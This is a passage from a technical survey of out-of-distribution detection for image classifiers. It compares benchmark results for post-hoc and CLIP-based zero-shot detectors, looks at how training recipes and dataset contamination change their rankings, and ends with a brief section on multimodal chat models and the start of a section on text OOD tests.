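Detectors with adjustable settings use the values that give the best AUROC on separate tuning images. For ImageNet, these are the other 5,000 validation images and 1,763 images held out from OpenImage-O. The OpenImage-O images come from the same collection as one of the far-OOD test sets, which may slightly favour detectors that respond to that collection's style, but this is still far stricter than tuning on the test images themselves.

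### No detector is best on every dataset

The table gives the mean AUROC for some of the scores introduced earlier.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | ImageNet-200, near-OOD | ImageNet-1K, near-OOD | ImageNet-1K, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% | 83.3% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Maximum logit | 87.5% | 82.9% | 76.5% | 89.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2% | 61.9% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% | 82.6% | 77.0% | 86.4% |
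| Nearest neighbour | 90.6% | 81.6% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ViM | 88.7% | 78.7% | 72.1% | 92.7% |
| ReAct | 87.1% | 81.9% | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 82.4% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

ASH is the best of these scores on ImageNet-1K and the worst on CIFAR-10. The nearest-neighbour score is the best on CIFAR-10 but is five points behind MSP on near-OOD images for ImageNet-1K. Methods that change the training are similarly inconsistent across the two datasets. RotPred, which also trains the network to recognise how far an image has been rotated, reached 92.7% on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10 but 76.5% for ImageNet-1K.

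Training on outliers helped mainly when the outliers resembled the test images. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, outlier exposure had a near-OOD AUROC of 88.3%, compared with 80.3% for MSP. Its training outliers were ImageNet pictures, and one of the two near-OOD test sets was Tiny ImageNet. On far-OOD images, its AUROC was 81.4%, lower than that of relative Mahalanobis distance, which uses no outliers.

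Changing the training images often helped too. AugMix, which blends each image with altered copies of itself, raised the near-OOD AUROC of ASH on ImageNet-1K from 78.2% to 82.2%, the highest figure in the study.

### Full-spectrum evaluation

In the full-spectrum version, Zhang and colleagues leave the OOD sets unchanged and add three sets of images to the ID side: 10,000 images with corruptions such as blur, the 30,000 renditions in ImageNet-R, and ImageNet-V2, a new sample of photographs of the same 1,000 classes.

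Most detectors lost more than ten points of near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K. MSP's score fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and its far-OOD AUROC from 85.2% to 72.3%. MOS, which sorts classes into broad groups, dropped the least, from 72.9% to 66.2%.

These figures understate the problem, because nearly half of the ID images are still ordinary photographs. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 images, so the ID side has 45,000 ordinary images and 50,000 added ones. MSP averages 60.8% over both groups, so its AUROC on the added images must be about 47%, slightly worse than guessing. Yang and colleagues found almost the same value, 48%, with ImageNet-R as the ID data and ImageNet-OOD as the OOD data. The corresponding figure for MOS is about 60%.

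Zhang and colleagues argue that a detector should accept these images, because a person would still recognise a cartoon dog and because rejecting them wastes the classifier's ability to handle changes in style. But the classifier's accuracy on the enlarged ID set was only 54.4%, which implies about 35% on the added images, so a perfect full-spectrum detector would accept many images that the classifier mislabels.

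### The near-OOD sets include an uncleaned one

SSB-hard is a reasonable choice in that its images, like those in ImageNet-OOD, come from ImageNet-21k and so differ little in style from the ID images. Zhang and colleagues deliberately included a set with this property in every near-OOD group. However, in their audit, Bitterwolf and colleagues found ImageNet-1K objects in 41.6% of the SSB-hard images they inspected.

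OpenOOD uses SSB-hard without cleaning it. Zhang and colleagues report removing overlapping images from Tiny ImageNet and Places365, but none from SSB-hard. They give its size as 49,000 images in 980 classes, or exactly 50 per class, which is the size of the full set.

As with the mislabelled images in CIFAR-10, if a share m of the images in an OOD set contain ID objects, a detector that correctly treats them as ID can reach an AUROC of only about 1 − m/2. For SSB-hard, this limit is 79%. Averaging it with a perfect score on NINCO gives a near-OOD ceiling of about 90%. The best result, 82.2%, is about 7 points below this ceiling and 18 points below 100%.

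The same calculation with the audited rates for the far-OOD sets gives a ceiling of about 94.5%, and Textures accounts for most of the gap below 100%. ASH already exceeds this ceiling at 95.7%, presumably because it rejects some images that contain ID objects. The audit used samples, so these ceilings are approximate, but further gains on the far-OOD average would be hard to interpret.

Contamination may also have influenced which ImageNet sets count as near-OOD. That grouping depends on how poorly detectors performed, and ID objects in an OOD set lower a good detector's AUROC. SSB-hard would probably be difficult anyway, since its classes are close in meaning to ImageNet-1K classes. The problem should be smaller on ImageNet-200, where most of the 1,000 classes counted in the audit are not ID.

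### Transformers and the training recipe

Zhang and colleagues also tested two torchvision transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, on ImageNet-1K. Both are about five points more accurate than the ResNet-50, but neither was noticeably better at OOD detection. ASH and ReAct did much worse on the transformers than on the ResNet, while relative Mahalanobis distance did better. Zhang and colleagues suspect that researchers had tailored most scores to convolutional networks.

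The training recipe is another cause. In *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025) compared the older and newer versions of torchvision's networks. The newer recipe raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.2% to 80.9% but lowered its mean AUROC with the maximum logit from 83.0% to 72.8%.

Xiong and colleagues traced most of the loss to two techniques that alter the training labels. Label smoothing takes a small part of each label, typically a tenth, from the correct class and spreads it equally over all the classes. Mixup blends two images and their labels in the same proportions. Both discourage large logits, and they found that the largest logit shrank by a greater percentage for ID images than for OOD images. For example, if an ID image's maximum logit falls by 40%, from 10 to 6, and an OOD image's falls by 20%, from 8 to 6.4, the detector now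 ranks the OOD image as more likely to be ID.

To separate the effects of these techniques, they trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-200 with one change at a time. With the maximum logit as the detection score, mean AUROC fell from 87.0% to 84.0% with label smoothing and to 85.1% with mixup and a related technique that pastes part of one image into another. It was 86.8% with random patch erasing or random image transformations. This is consistent with the benefit Zhang and colleagues saw from AugMix, which alters images but not their labels.

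Label smoothing and mixup do much of their damage in the last layer, so Xiong and colleagues froze the features and refitted that layer without them. The supplement to *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* gives the results with the maximum logit.

| Network and recipe | Accuracy | AUROC, near-OOD | AUROC, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older | 76.2% | 76.5% | 89.6% |
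| ResNet-50, newer | 80.9% | 69.2% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-50, newer, last layer refitted | 80.3% | 78.7% | 87.5% |
| Swin-T, newer | 81.6% | 75.7% | 84.8% |
| Swin-T, newer, last layer refitted | 81.3% | 81.0% | 91.0% |
| ViT-B/16, newer | 81.1% | 68.3% | 83.5% |
| ViT-B/16, newer, last layer refitted | 81.0% | 79.8% | 91.9% |

The transformers have the same accuracies as those in OpenOOD, so they are almost certainly the same networks. Before refitting, both do worse than the older ResNet-50, but afterwards both do better than either ResNet-50 in the table, refitted or not. So at least with the maximum logit, OpenOOD's finding that transformers have no advantage depended on how torchvision's developers had trained them. The study includes no older version of either transformer, so it shows the effect of refitting on transformers but not the effect of changing the full recipe.

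These transformers were trained only on ImageNet-1K, so we can learn little from them about the large-scale pre-training behind the early CIFAR results. Zhang and colleagues also tested two more broadly trained models, CLIP as a zero-shot detector and DINOv2 with a linear classifier on its frozen features. They compared both with a ViT trained only on ImageNet-1K, using MSP and the maximum logit. CLIP was substantially better than the ViT on far-OOD images, but its results on near-OOD images were mixed. DINOv2 was better than the ViT in every OOD test and also more accurate. If this ViT was the one in the table above, part of DINOv2's advantage comes from the damage to the ViT's logits.

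### Does the ranking survive a different network?

The newer recipe also changes how the detectors rank. On the older ResNet-50, Xiong and colleagues report mean AUROCs of 84.0% for ASH and 80.6% for nearest neighbours. On the newer one, ASH drops to 53.5%, while nearest neighbours drops only to 79.9%. A developer who chose ASH from the leaderboard and used it with the newer weights from the same library would have a detector barely better than guessing.

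Doubts about whether rankings are stable predate OpenOOD. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared MSP, ODIN, Mahalanobis distance and a distance score of their own on 16 pairs of small image datasets, using a ResNet-34. No score beat any other on all 16 pairs. Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on 12 pairs when the network had all the training data, but on only three when it had a tenth of it. They attribute this to the large amount of data needed to estimate the covariance matrix.

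Tajwar and colleagues also constructed two simple two-dimensional datasets to show that the inconsistency is not just a matter of implementation. In the first, the OOD points lie far from the ID points and from the boundary between the two classes. A linear classifier grows more confident with distance from the boundary, so MSP has an AUROC of 0%, while the distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 100%. In the second, the OOD points lie near the boundary and close to a few stray ID points, and MSP reaches 100% while the distance score reaches 32.5%. They conclude that OOD detection is too broad a problem for one method to be best, though none of their experiments used transformers.

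A much larger study, *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), isolates the effect of training by testing 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet-1K but with different recipes. It uses the five OOD sets from OpenOOD plus handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing and NINCO's synthetic unit tests.

Average AUROC across all detectors and OOD sets rose with classification accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, and then fell slightly. The rank correlation was 0.38 below that point and −0.08 above it. The correlation above it is so weak that accuracy is better described as uninformative in that range than as harmful. Individual training recipes could still lower AUROC substantially, and torchvision's newer one reduced the average from 89.1% to 74.3%.

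Krumpl and colleagues then divided the variation in AUROC among its sources. The type of OOD data accounted for 34%, the network alone for 10% and the detector alone for 7%. Another 21% came from the pairing of detector and network, meaning that some detectors did unusually well or badly on particular networks. A leaderboard that uses one network per dataset cannot separate this effect from a detector's general quality. These shares depend on which networks are tested. The 56 include many trained to resist adversarial attacks and one with random filters, and the pairing might account for less of the variation among more typical networks.

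SCALE, which rescales features much as ASH does, had the best average rank, but that was 5.2 out of 21, so it was often not the best choice for a given network. Gram, which looks for unusual correlations between activations in several layers, was steadier. Its AUROC was on average only about 1.7 points lower on the other networks than on the original ResNet-50. ReAct, a specialised score, fails with the newer recipes because they change the pattern of large feature values that it caps. Its FPR95 on the iNaturalist plants was 17% with the original network, 40% with mixup and 89% with torchvision's newer recipe.

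An appendix covers four versions of ViT-B/16, also trained only on ImageNet-1K. They were more accurate than the original ResNet-50 but no better at OOD detection. Nearest neighbours, relative Mahalanobis distance and Gram still performed comparatively well, while scores that reshape features did much worse. Krumpl and colleagues call these results preliminary. In *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection*, Müller and Hein (2024) analysed a larger pool of ViTs and also found that the type of pre-training strongly affects which detector works well.

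Classification accuracy can still be a good guide to OOD detection performance among models trained in similar ways. *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues, 2023) compared CLIP models on four benchmarks without fine-tuning them. Accuracy explained at least 92% of the variation in their OOD detection performance.

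Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier varied both the architecture and the training method, comparing VGG-13, a convolutional network, with a fine-tuned ViT on four ID datasets of small images. They grouped detectors whose ranks were statistically indistinguishable instead of naming a single best one. On VGG-13, energy and the maximum logit were most often in the top group for near-OOD data, but scores based on the geometry of the features replaced them as the OOD data became more distant. The ViT did not show this shift, and scores based on the main directions of the training features were among the best at every distance.

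They also question OpenOOD's division into near and far. They measured the distance between datasets with CLIP features and sorted the OOD sets into near, middle and far groups. Images of house numbers fell in the middle group for CIFAR but the far group for Tiny ImageNet. With CIFAR-100 and the ViT, a two-way split left eight detectors tied on far-OOD data, while the three-way split gave one clear winner in the middle group and two in the far group.

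Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict which detectors would work well on a new network, using only measures of how tightly each class's training features cluster and how well the class means align with the classifier's weights. A predictor fitted to VGG-13 networks produced shortlists of about eight of the 22 detectors for ResNet-18 networks. The performance gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best of all 22 was 55–80% smaller than the gap for the strongest fixed choice. A user would still have to pick the best detector from the shortlist without OOD data. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned ViTs, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well.

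### A shared leaderboard without a single average

These results cast more doubt on OpenOOD's rankings than on the case for shared tests. Xiong et al. and Krumpl et al. could show that rankings change with the training recipe because they kept OpenOOD's data and evaluation procedure fixed. Common rules also help expose scores that depended on favourable tuning. ODIN, for example, was originally tuned on test samples. When it was tuned on separate images, its near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 82.9%, five points below the MSP baseline it was meant to improve on.

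One faulty implementation in shared code can affect many papers. In Zhang and colleagues' results, Gram is one of the weakest detectors, with a near-OOD AUROC of 61.7% on ImageNet-1K. Krumpl and colleagues used a different version of the OpenOOD code because that version's implementation of Gram followed the original and used intermediate layers. In their results, Gram was one of the most consistent detectors. The two studies also used different OOD sets, so the implementation may not explain the whole change. Because the code is public, other researchers can find and correct such differences in implementation.

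A single average is harder to justify, because it gives fixed weights to OOD sets that matter differently to different users and hides how the results depend on the network. Krumpl and colleagues call for benchmarks that test each detector on many networks with different training recipes. This is practical for detectors that work on already trained networks, because researchers can reuse existing ones. Methods that change the training would need much more computation, with a new training run for every recipe.

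## CLIP and other image-text models used without training

A zero-shot detector built on an image-text model such as CLIP needs only the names of the ID classes. To change those classes from cats and dogs to 200 species of bird, the user replaces the two names with 200 others, without retraining the network.

*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) defines in-distribution (ID) by the task's list of class names, not by the 400 million captioned pictures in CLIP's pre-training data. A high AUROC therefore shows that the model separates pictures that fit the list from pictures that don't, even if pre-training covered every "OOD" class.

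### Maximum Concept Matching

Ming and colleagues' detector, Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), first puts each of the K class names into a phrase such as "this is a photo of a cat". It then computes the cosine similarity s_i between CLIP's vectors for the picture and for each phrase, applies softmax, and takes the largest value:

MCM = max over i of exp(s_i / τ) / (exp(s_1 / τ) + … + exp(s_K / τ))

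MCM is MSP with text similarities as the logits. The temperature τ controls how much softmax exaggerates the differences between similarities, and Ming and colleagues mostly set it to 1. In CLIP, the cosine similarity is typically about 0.3 for an image and a matching phrase and 0.1 for a poor match. Suppose a cat photograph has similarities of 0.30 to "cat" and 0.20 to "dog", and an airplane photograph has similarities of 0.16 and 0.15 to the same labels. Their MCM scores are 0.525 and 0.502. The small gap doesn't matter for AUROC and FPR95, which depend only on the order of the scores.

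Ming and colleagues added softmax because an OOD picture tends to match all the names about equally, while an ID picture matches one name much better than the rest. With ImageNet-1K as the ID data, softmax lowered mean FPR95 on Huang and Li's four OOD sets from 69.1%, using the largest cosine alone, to 42.7%. But the better formula depended on the label list. When the ID classes were 37 breeds of cat and dog, FPR95 was 0.1% with the largest cosine alone and 1.7% with softmax.

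With a larger CLIP model, MCM had a slightly higher AUROC on ImageNet-1K than MOS, which needs training (91.5% versus 90.1%). But when Ming and colleagues used labels to train a linear classifier on the same CLIP model's image features, the classifier's energy score had a lower FPR95 than MCM (29.4% versus 38.2%).

The wording also matters. Averaging the text vectors from five phrasings, such as "a blurry photo of a cat", lowered MCM's FPR95 from 38.2% to 35.2%. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* that such detectors withstand common image noise but are highly sensitive to phrasing.

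### NegLabel: unrelated words as decoys

MCM compares a picture only with the names of the ID classes, so a picture of an airplane has no better match than "cat". Adding the names of the OOD classes had helped CLIP greatly on the CIFAR pair in 2021, but developers rarely know those names. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds thousands of unrelated words instead.

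Their detector, NegLabel, takes its candidates from the nouns and adjectives in WordNet. It compares each candidate's text vector with those of all the ID names and keeps the 10,000 least similar words. To judge similarity, it uses roughly the top 5% mark of a candidate's similarities and ignores the few closest names, so that one odd ID name cannot rule out a useful word. The score is the share of the total match that goes to ID names:

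NegLabel = A / (A + B)

A is the sum of exp(s_i / τ) over the ID names, and B is the same sum over the decoys, with τ = 0.01. Suppose the only decoy is "aviation", which has a similarity of 0.25 to the airplane and 0.10 to the cat photograph. The airplane's score is then about 0.0002, and the cat photograph's is almost exactly 1.

An in-distribution image can match a decoy word by chance, and the risk grows with the number of decoys. Jiang and colleagues therefore split the decoys into 100 groups, compute a score with each group and average the scores.

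Jiang and colleagues explain why so many words help by treating each decoy as a separate yes-or-no test. Suppose an ID picture matches any given decoy with a probability of 1% and an OOD picture with a probability of 2%. With 100 decoys, the expected numbers of matches are 1 and 2, and chance can easily reverse their order. With 10,000 decoys, the expected numbers are 100 and 200, with standard deviations of about 10 and 14, so the two ranges of counts hardly overlap. Real words are not independent tests, as they acknowledge, and adding more words eventually makes detection worse. The table gives the mean FPR95 across Huang and Li's four OOD sets, with ImageNet-1K as the ID data.

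| Number of decoys | Words least similar to the ID names | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.2% | 45.0% |
| 1,000 | 36.1% | 35.7% |
| 10,000 | 25.4% | 34.7% |
| 50,000 | 31.7% | 34.0% |

The 100 least similar words are useless because they are also far from the OOD pictures. These figures come from the test sets, so 10,000 may not be the best number for other data.

NegLabel also works well when the style of the images changes. When Jiang and colleagues used the cartoons, paintings and other renditions in ImageNet-R as the ID data, NegLabel's FPR95 was 20.6%, against 76.7% for MCM. They attribute this to the sum over ID names. If a cartoon terrier matches several breeds of dog, its MCM score falls, but all those matches raise its NegLabel score. The OOD images were plants, scenes and textures, which makes this an easier test than separating ImageNet-R from ImageNet-OOD, where detectors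 on ordinary classifiers did worse than chance.

### Scores on the ImageNet tests in 2026

*Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares these detectors on OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K test. AdaNeg, in the third row, adjusts its decoys during testing.

| Detector | AUROC, near-OOD | AUROC, far-OOD | FPR95, near-OOD | FPR95, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
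| MCM | 60.1% | 84.8% | 79.0% | 68.5% |
| NegLabel | 75.2% | 94.9% | 69.5% | 23.7% |
| AdaNeg with NegLabel | 76.7% | 96.4% | 67.5% | 17.3% |
| Hu and colleagues' method | 85.8% | 97.7% | 52.9% | 13.2% |

NegLabel lowers FPR95 relative to MCM by 45 points on far-OOD images but by less than 10 on near-OOD images. Its selection rule probably contributes to this difference, because it discards words close to the ID names, including the names of many near-OOD classes. On near-OOD images, NegLabel's AUROC was also seven points below that of the best trained detector in OpenOOD, ASH on a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix (82.2%). The new method is the first in the table to exceed that score.

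Hu and colleagues argue that the text vector for "cat" is a poor substitute for the best class centre among the image vectors. Their method starts with the text vectors of the ID names and NegLabel's 10,000 decoys, then adjusts them as unlabelled test pictures arrive. It uses pictures with a NegLabel score of at least 0.95 to adjust the ID vectors and those with a score of at most 0.05 to adjust the decoy vectors. It makes no adjustment for the rest. The final score has the same form as NegLabel's but uses the adjusted vectors.

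They also prove a lower bound on the distance between the text vectors and the best class centres. The bound comes from the part of each text vector that lies outside the space spanned by the image vectors. This CLIP model's vectors have 512 dimensions, so 512 linearly independent image vectors would span the whole space and make the bound zero. The theorem may therefore guarantee nothing for a large image collection, and the case for the method rests on its experimental results.

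Those results depend on learning from the OOD test images, without their labels. A benchmark supplies thousands of these images from a few datasets. A deployed system might receive one OOD input in a hundred, of many different kinds, so it would have much less to learn from. The 85.8% is therefore not directly comparable with the AUROC of a detector that does not change during testing.

The far-OOD results are hard to compare because some of the OOD test images contain ImageNet objects (ID contamination). We estimated earlier that a detector that correctly accepts these objects can reach an AUROC of at most about 94.5%, and the last three detectors in the table exceed that. On Huang and Li's older test, a perfect detector is expected to have an FPR95 of 21% or more. Hu and colleagues report a mean of 12.8%, so their method probably also rejects many ImageNet objects.

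Image features alone may work better than text for detecting near-OOD images. Zhao and colleagues compared frozen models on NINCO and ImageNet-O, another hard set. DINOv2 with the nearest-neighbour score had a mean FPR95 of 8.9%, while SigCLIP, an image-text model, had 77.2% with the best of four scores. They suggest that captions describe a picture too loosely to teach a model fine details. The 8.9% is surprisingly low, given that the larger EVA02-L accepted 16.9% of NINCO's images after training on ImageNet labels. Unlike MCM and NegLabel, DINOv2 with this score needs a collection of ID pictures to measure distances from.

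### Seventeen ID datasets

Most tests of zero-shot detectors use ImageNet as the ID data. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) checked whether the ranking of detectors holds on other datasets. They ran seven detectors with CLIP on 17 ID datasets, including birds, food, satellite images, sketches and handwritten digits. For CIFAR and the digits, they used the OOD test sets that OpenOOD pairs with those datasets. For most of the others, they used OpenOOD's five OOD sets for ImageNet.

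MSP and MCM differ here only in temperature. MSP uses CLIP's built-in scaling, which magnifies differences between similarities much more than MCM's does. GL-MCM adds a similar score computed from small regions of the picture. Mahalanobis distance uses unlabelled ID pictures, which CLIP first sorts into classes. The table gives the FPR95 for eight of the datasets.

| ID dataset | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy | MCM | GL-MCM | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
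|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 68% | 75% | 97% | 61% | 51% | 96% | 47% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 77% | 2% | 21% | 23% | 47% | 2% | 2% |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 34% | 34% | 95% | 27% | 22% | 27% | 24% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 98% | 61% | 22% | 98% | 88% | 0% | 38% |
| Quickdraw (line drawings) | 97% | 40% | 16% | 97% | 96% | 0% | 45% |
| Painting | 89% | 99% | 99% | 90% | 83% | 90% | 50% |
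| CIFAR-100 | 87% | 65% | 78% | 83% | 68% | 39% | 89% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 35% | 24% | 33% | 32% | 32% | 0% | 70% |

Every detector accepted more than 80% of the OOD images on at least one dataset. Mahalanobis distance had the lowest mean, 34.9%, but accepted 96% on ImageNet-1K. The mean excludes a texture dataset because some of its images were also in the OOD set. NegLabel's worst result, 89% on CIFAR-100, was lower than any other detector's worst result.

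De la Jara and colleagues did not remove OOD images that belong to an ID class, except where whole datasets overlapped. If "chair" is an ID class in the painting dataset, a photograph of a chair still counts as OOD, and a detector that accepts it is marked wrong even though chair is an ID class. All four results above 80% for the maximum logit come from paintings, clip art, sketches and infographics, so its failures may partly reflect these shared classes. They don't account for the general finding, because five of the other six detectors also exceeded 80% on ImageNet-1K or CIFAR-100, with the test sets designed for them, and GL-MCM reached 88% on satellite images, which have little in common with the OOD photographs.

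NegLabel's advantage also depended on the ID data. It did better than MCM by 13.1 points on ImageNet-1K, but worse by 6.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 38.4 on MNIST. De la Jara and colleagues trace this to the vocabulary. NegLabel chose almost the same decoys for each ID dataset they checked, overlapping the ImageNet list by 89.5–93.0%. WordNet, which also supplied ImageNet's class names, covers the likely alternatives to an ImageNet object well, but it helps much less in telling a handwritten 7 from other small images.

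Even the 13-point gain on ImageNet-1K is uncertain. On the same five OOD sets and with the same size of CLIP model, Hu and colleagues' figures average 73% for MCM and 42% for NegLabel, a gap of 31 points. NegLabel's results are fairly close in the two papers, so most of the discrepancy comes from MCM's results. Differences in temperature or phrasing might explain it.

### Changing only the image-text model

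De la Jara and colleagues then compared CLIP with two newer image-text models, SigLIP2 and PE-Core. The comparison covers 13 settings, one of which averages the six styles of a single collection, such as paintings and sketches. It leaves out Mahalanobis distance and NegLabel, so the remaining five scores need only the class names and the picture.

The best detection score changed with the model in 7 of the 13 settings. On Caltech-101 with CLIP, MSP was best at 32.6% (lower is better), and the maximum logit was second worst at 45.5%. With SigLIP2 and PE-Core, the maximum logit was best, at 10.9% and 12.4%. Chance explains few of these changes, because in 33 of the 39 combinations of setting and model, the best score came first in more than 95% of resampled tests.

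Despite the reversals, the maximum logit had the lowest average FPR95 of the five scores over the 13 settings with all three models: 41% with CLIP, 31% with SigLIP2 and 27% with PE-Core. It would be a sensible default for a developer who knew nothing about the ID data. On ImageNet-1K with CLIP, though, its FPR95 was 22 points higher than GL-MCM's.

### Why the rankings reverse

Like MSP, MCM discards information about how strongly a picture matches anything on the list, while the maximum logit keeps it. For a list of three names, a picture with logits (12, 10, 10) and one with logits (4, 2, 2) both have a largest softmax probability of 0.787, but their maximum logits are 12 and 4.

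De la Jara and colleagues call the largest logit the level, and its distance above the average logit the sharpness. Here the levels are 12 and 4, and the sharpness is 1.33 for both. They show that when the temperature is large compared with the spread of the logits, MCM is approximately

1/K + (largest logit − average logit) / (Kτ)

so it ranks pictures by sharpness alone. At MCM's usual temperature the approximation is almost exact, and replacing MCM with the plain difference changed FPR95 by less than 0.2 points on their main benchmarks. Energy, which they computed from the unscaled cosines, instead follows the average logit closely.

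Which signal is useful depends on the label list. The cosines below are invented to show how.

| Picture | Label list | Best match | Average match | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby cat (ID) | 1,000 ImageNet names | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Unlisted plant (OOD) | 1,000 ImageNet names | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Herring gull (ID) | 200 bird names | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Unlisted plant (OOD) | 200 bird names | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

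ImageNet's names are so varied that almost any photograph matches one of them fairly well. The cat and the plant therefore have similar best-match scores, but the cat's is further above its own average. On the bird list, a gull matches every name quite well and several gull names almost equally, so its best score is barely above its average. The plant matches no bird name well. The level of the best score separates the gull from the plant easily, but its sharpness, meaning how far it stands above the average, hardly does. On the real bird dataset, CUB-200, MCM had an FPR95 of 23% and the maximum logit had 2%. On ImageNet-1K the order was reversed, with 61% for MCM and 75% for the maximum logit.

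A longer list of class names can change how detection scores rank, even if the added names are of the same kind. When De la Jara and colleagues tested random subsets of the ImageNet classes against a fixed group of OOD sets, the maximum logit fell further behind MCM as the number of classes grew. A developer who adds products to a catalogue may therefore need to test the detector again, even if the images and the model stay the same.

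Satellite images and line drawings cause a different problem. CLIP learned mainly from ordinary web pictures, and these ID images match none of their class names sharply, so MCM is close to useless at 98% and 97%. *COOkeD* (2025) reports a similar weakness with textures, where a small ResNet-18 trained on texture images detected near-OOD images much better than zero-shot CLIP, though it found zero-shot CLIP generally stronger on far-OOD images. On an almond-sorting task in *ICONIC-444*, three CLIP-based detectors generally did worse than specialised ones, and CLIP also classified the ID images poorly.

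### Combining level and sharpness

De la Jara and colleagues propose the Complementary Evidence Guard (CEG), a wrapper for existing detectors. It computes the detector's own score, a level and a sharpness for each picture. The level and sharpness use both the whole picture and small regions of it. CEG converts each value to a percentile among 1,000 unlabelled ID pictures and takes the lowest of the three, so one abnormal value is enough to reject a picture. For example, a picture at the 80th percentile for its MCM score, the 70th for sharpness and the 2nd for level gets a score of 0.02.

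The main test used ImageNet-1K, ImageNet-200, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST, with equal weight for the ImageNet pair, the CIFAR pair and MNIST.

| Detector with CLIP | FPR95 alone | FPR95 with CEG |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 68.0% | 32.1% |
| NegLabel | 56.4% | 29.2% |
| MCM | 42.6% | 30.5% |
| Maximum logit | 40.2% | 30.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 40.0% | 21.7% |
| GL-MCM | 38.1% | 28.8% |

The guard nearly removes the differences between the scores that use only class names, so the initial choice among them matters much less. The gain also depends on what the extra values measure, since replacing level and sharpness with random noise raised MCM's FPR95 to 54.1%.

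De la Jara and colleagues developed the guard on smaller samples of the same five tasks, so the table is not an independent test. They fixed its settings before trying SigLIP2 and PE-Core. With the guard, MCM's average FPR95 fell by 14.3 points on SigLIP2 and 8.6 points on PE-Core, but it rose on five of the ten individual tasks. With the maximum logit on SigLIP2, the average worsened from 28.8% to 30.3%. In a broader check on nine versions of the three models, the guard made 55 of 135 results worse, one by 16 points.

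A milder version of the guard gives two-thirds of the weight to the original score. It improved 110 of the 135 results and never made one worse by more than about one point, but its average gain was 1.5 points, compared with 5.7 for the full guard. De la Jara and colleagues chose this weight after seeing where the full guard failed, so the milder version also needs testing on new data.

The guard helps least when an OOD picture looks normal by all three measures. On SSB-hard, whose classes are close in meaning to ImageNet's, MCM with CLIP accepted 88.7% of the images without the guard and 85.5% with it. ID contamination accounts for some of this, but a perfect detector would accept only about 40%. The guard also needs 1,000 ID pictures, which makes a zero-shot detector less convenient, although the pictures don't need labels.

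### Asking a chat model to reject an image

Multimodal chat models can take the list of class names in a prompt and answer in words. In *Reflexive Guidance*, Kim, Lee and Hwang (2024) gave several of these models the 200 class names of ImageNet-200 plus the option "none of these classes", and asked for a confidence for every option. They applied softmax to these confidences and used the largest value among the 200 ID classes as the OOD score. They ran the test on a quarter of OpenOOD's images.

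| Model | Usable answers | AUROC, NINCO | AUROC, SSB-hard | AUROC, iNaturalist plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP (not a chat model) | 100% | 85.3% | 78.4% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 92.1% | 81.4% | 97.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91.9% | 89.0% | 77.4% | 97.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.4% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 94.9% |
| InternVL2-76B (open-weight) | 97.4% | 72.3% | 62.4% | 95.6% |

GPT-4o did better than OpenCLIP on all three sets. The main results leave out answers that broke the required format, so each model's figures cover somewhat different images. A deployed system would need a rule for the 15% of cases in which GPT-4o gave no usable answer. Much stronger models have since replaced these 2024 models, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

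Confidence stated in words can also make FPR95 misleading. InternVL2-76B had an AUROC of 95.6% on the plants but an FPR95 of 100%, probably because it gave the same very low score to many OOD images and to more than 5% of the ID images. Any threshold that accepts 95% of the ID images must then be low enough to accept all the OOD images too.

Kim and colleagues improved the results by first prompting the model with the picture to generate names of similar and dissimilar things, then adding those names to the list. This resembles NegLabel, but the added names are new for each picture. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) also uses chat models to generate OOD class names. With both LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, it did better on far-OOD images than EOE, an earlier method that gets its extra names from a language model.

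*OODBench* (2026) measures whether chat models correctly answer questions about OOD objects, which is a different skill from rejecting the objects. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 86.7% on ID images to 74.9% on one OOD set and 58.9% on a harder one. Prompting Gemini to reason step by step raised its accuracy on the harder set from 57.0% to 68.9% but lowered it on the easier set from 77.3% to 68.6%.

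## Text from another corpus as the unfamiliar input

Most out-of-distribution (OOD) tests for text follow the pattern of the early image tests. A researcher fine-tunes a pre-trained language model on one dataset, such as film reviews, and uses other datasets, such as newsgroup posts or sentences from a translation corpus, as the OOD data. These texts differ from the reviews in length, layout and style as well as topic, and a detector can use any of these differences.

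### Film reviews against other kinds of text

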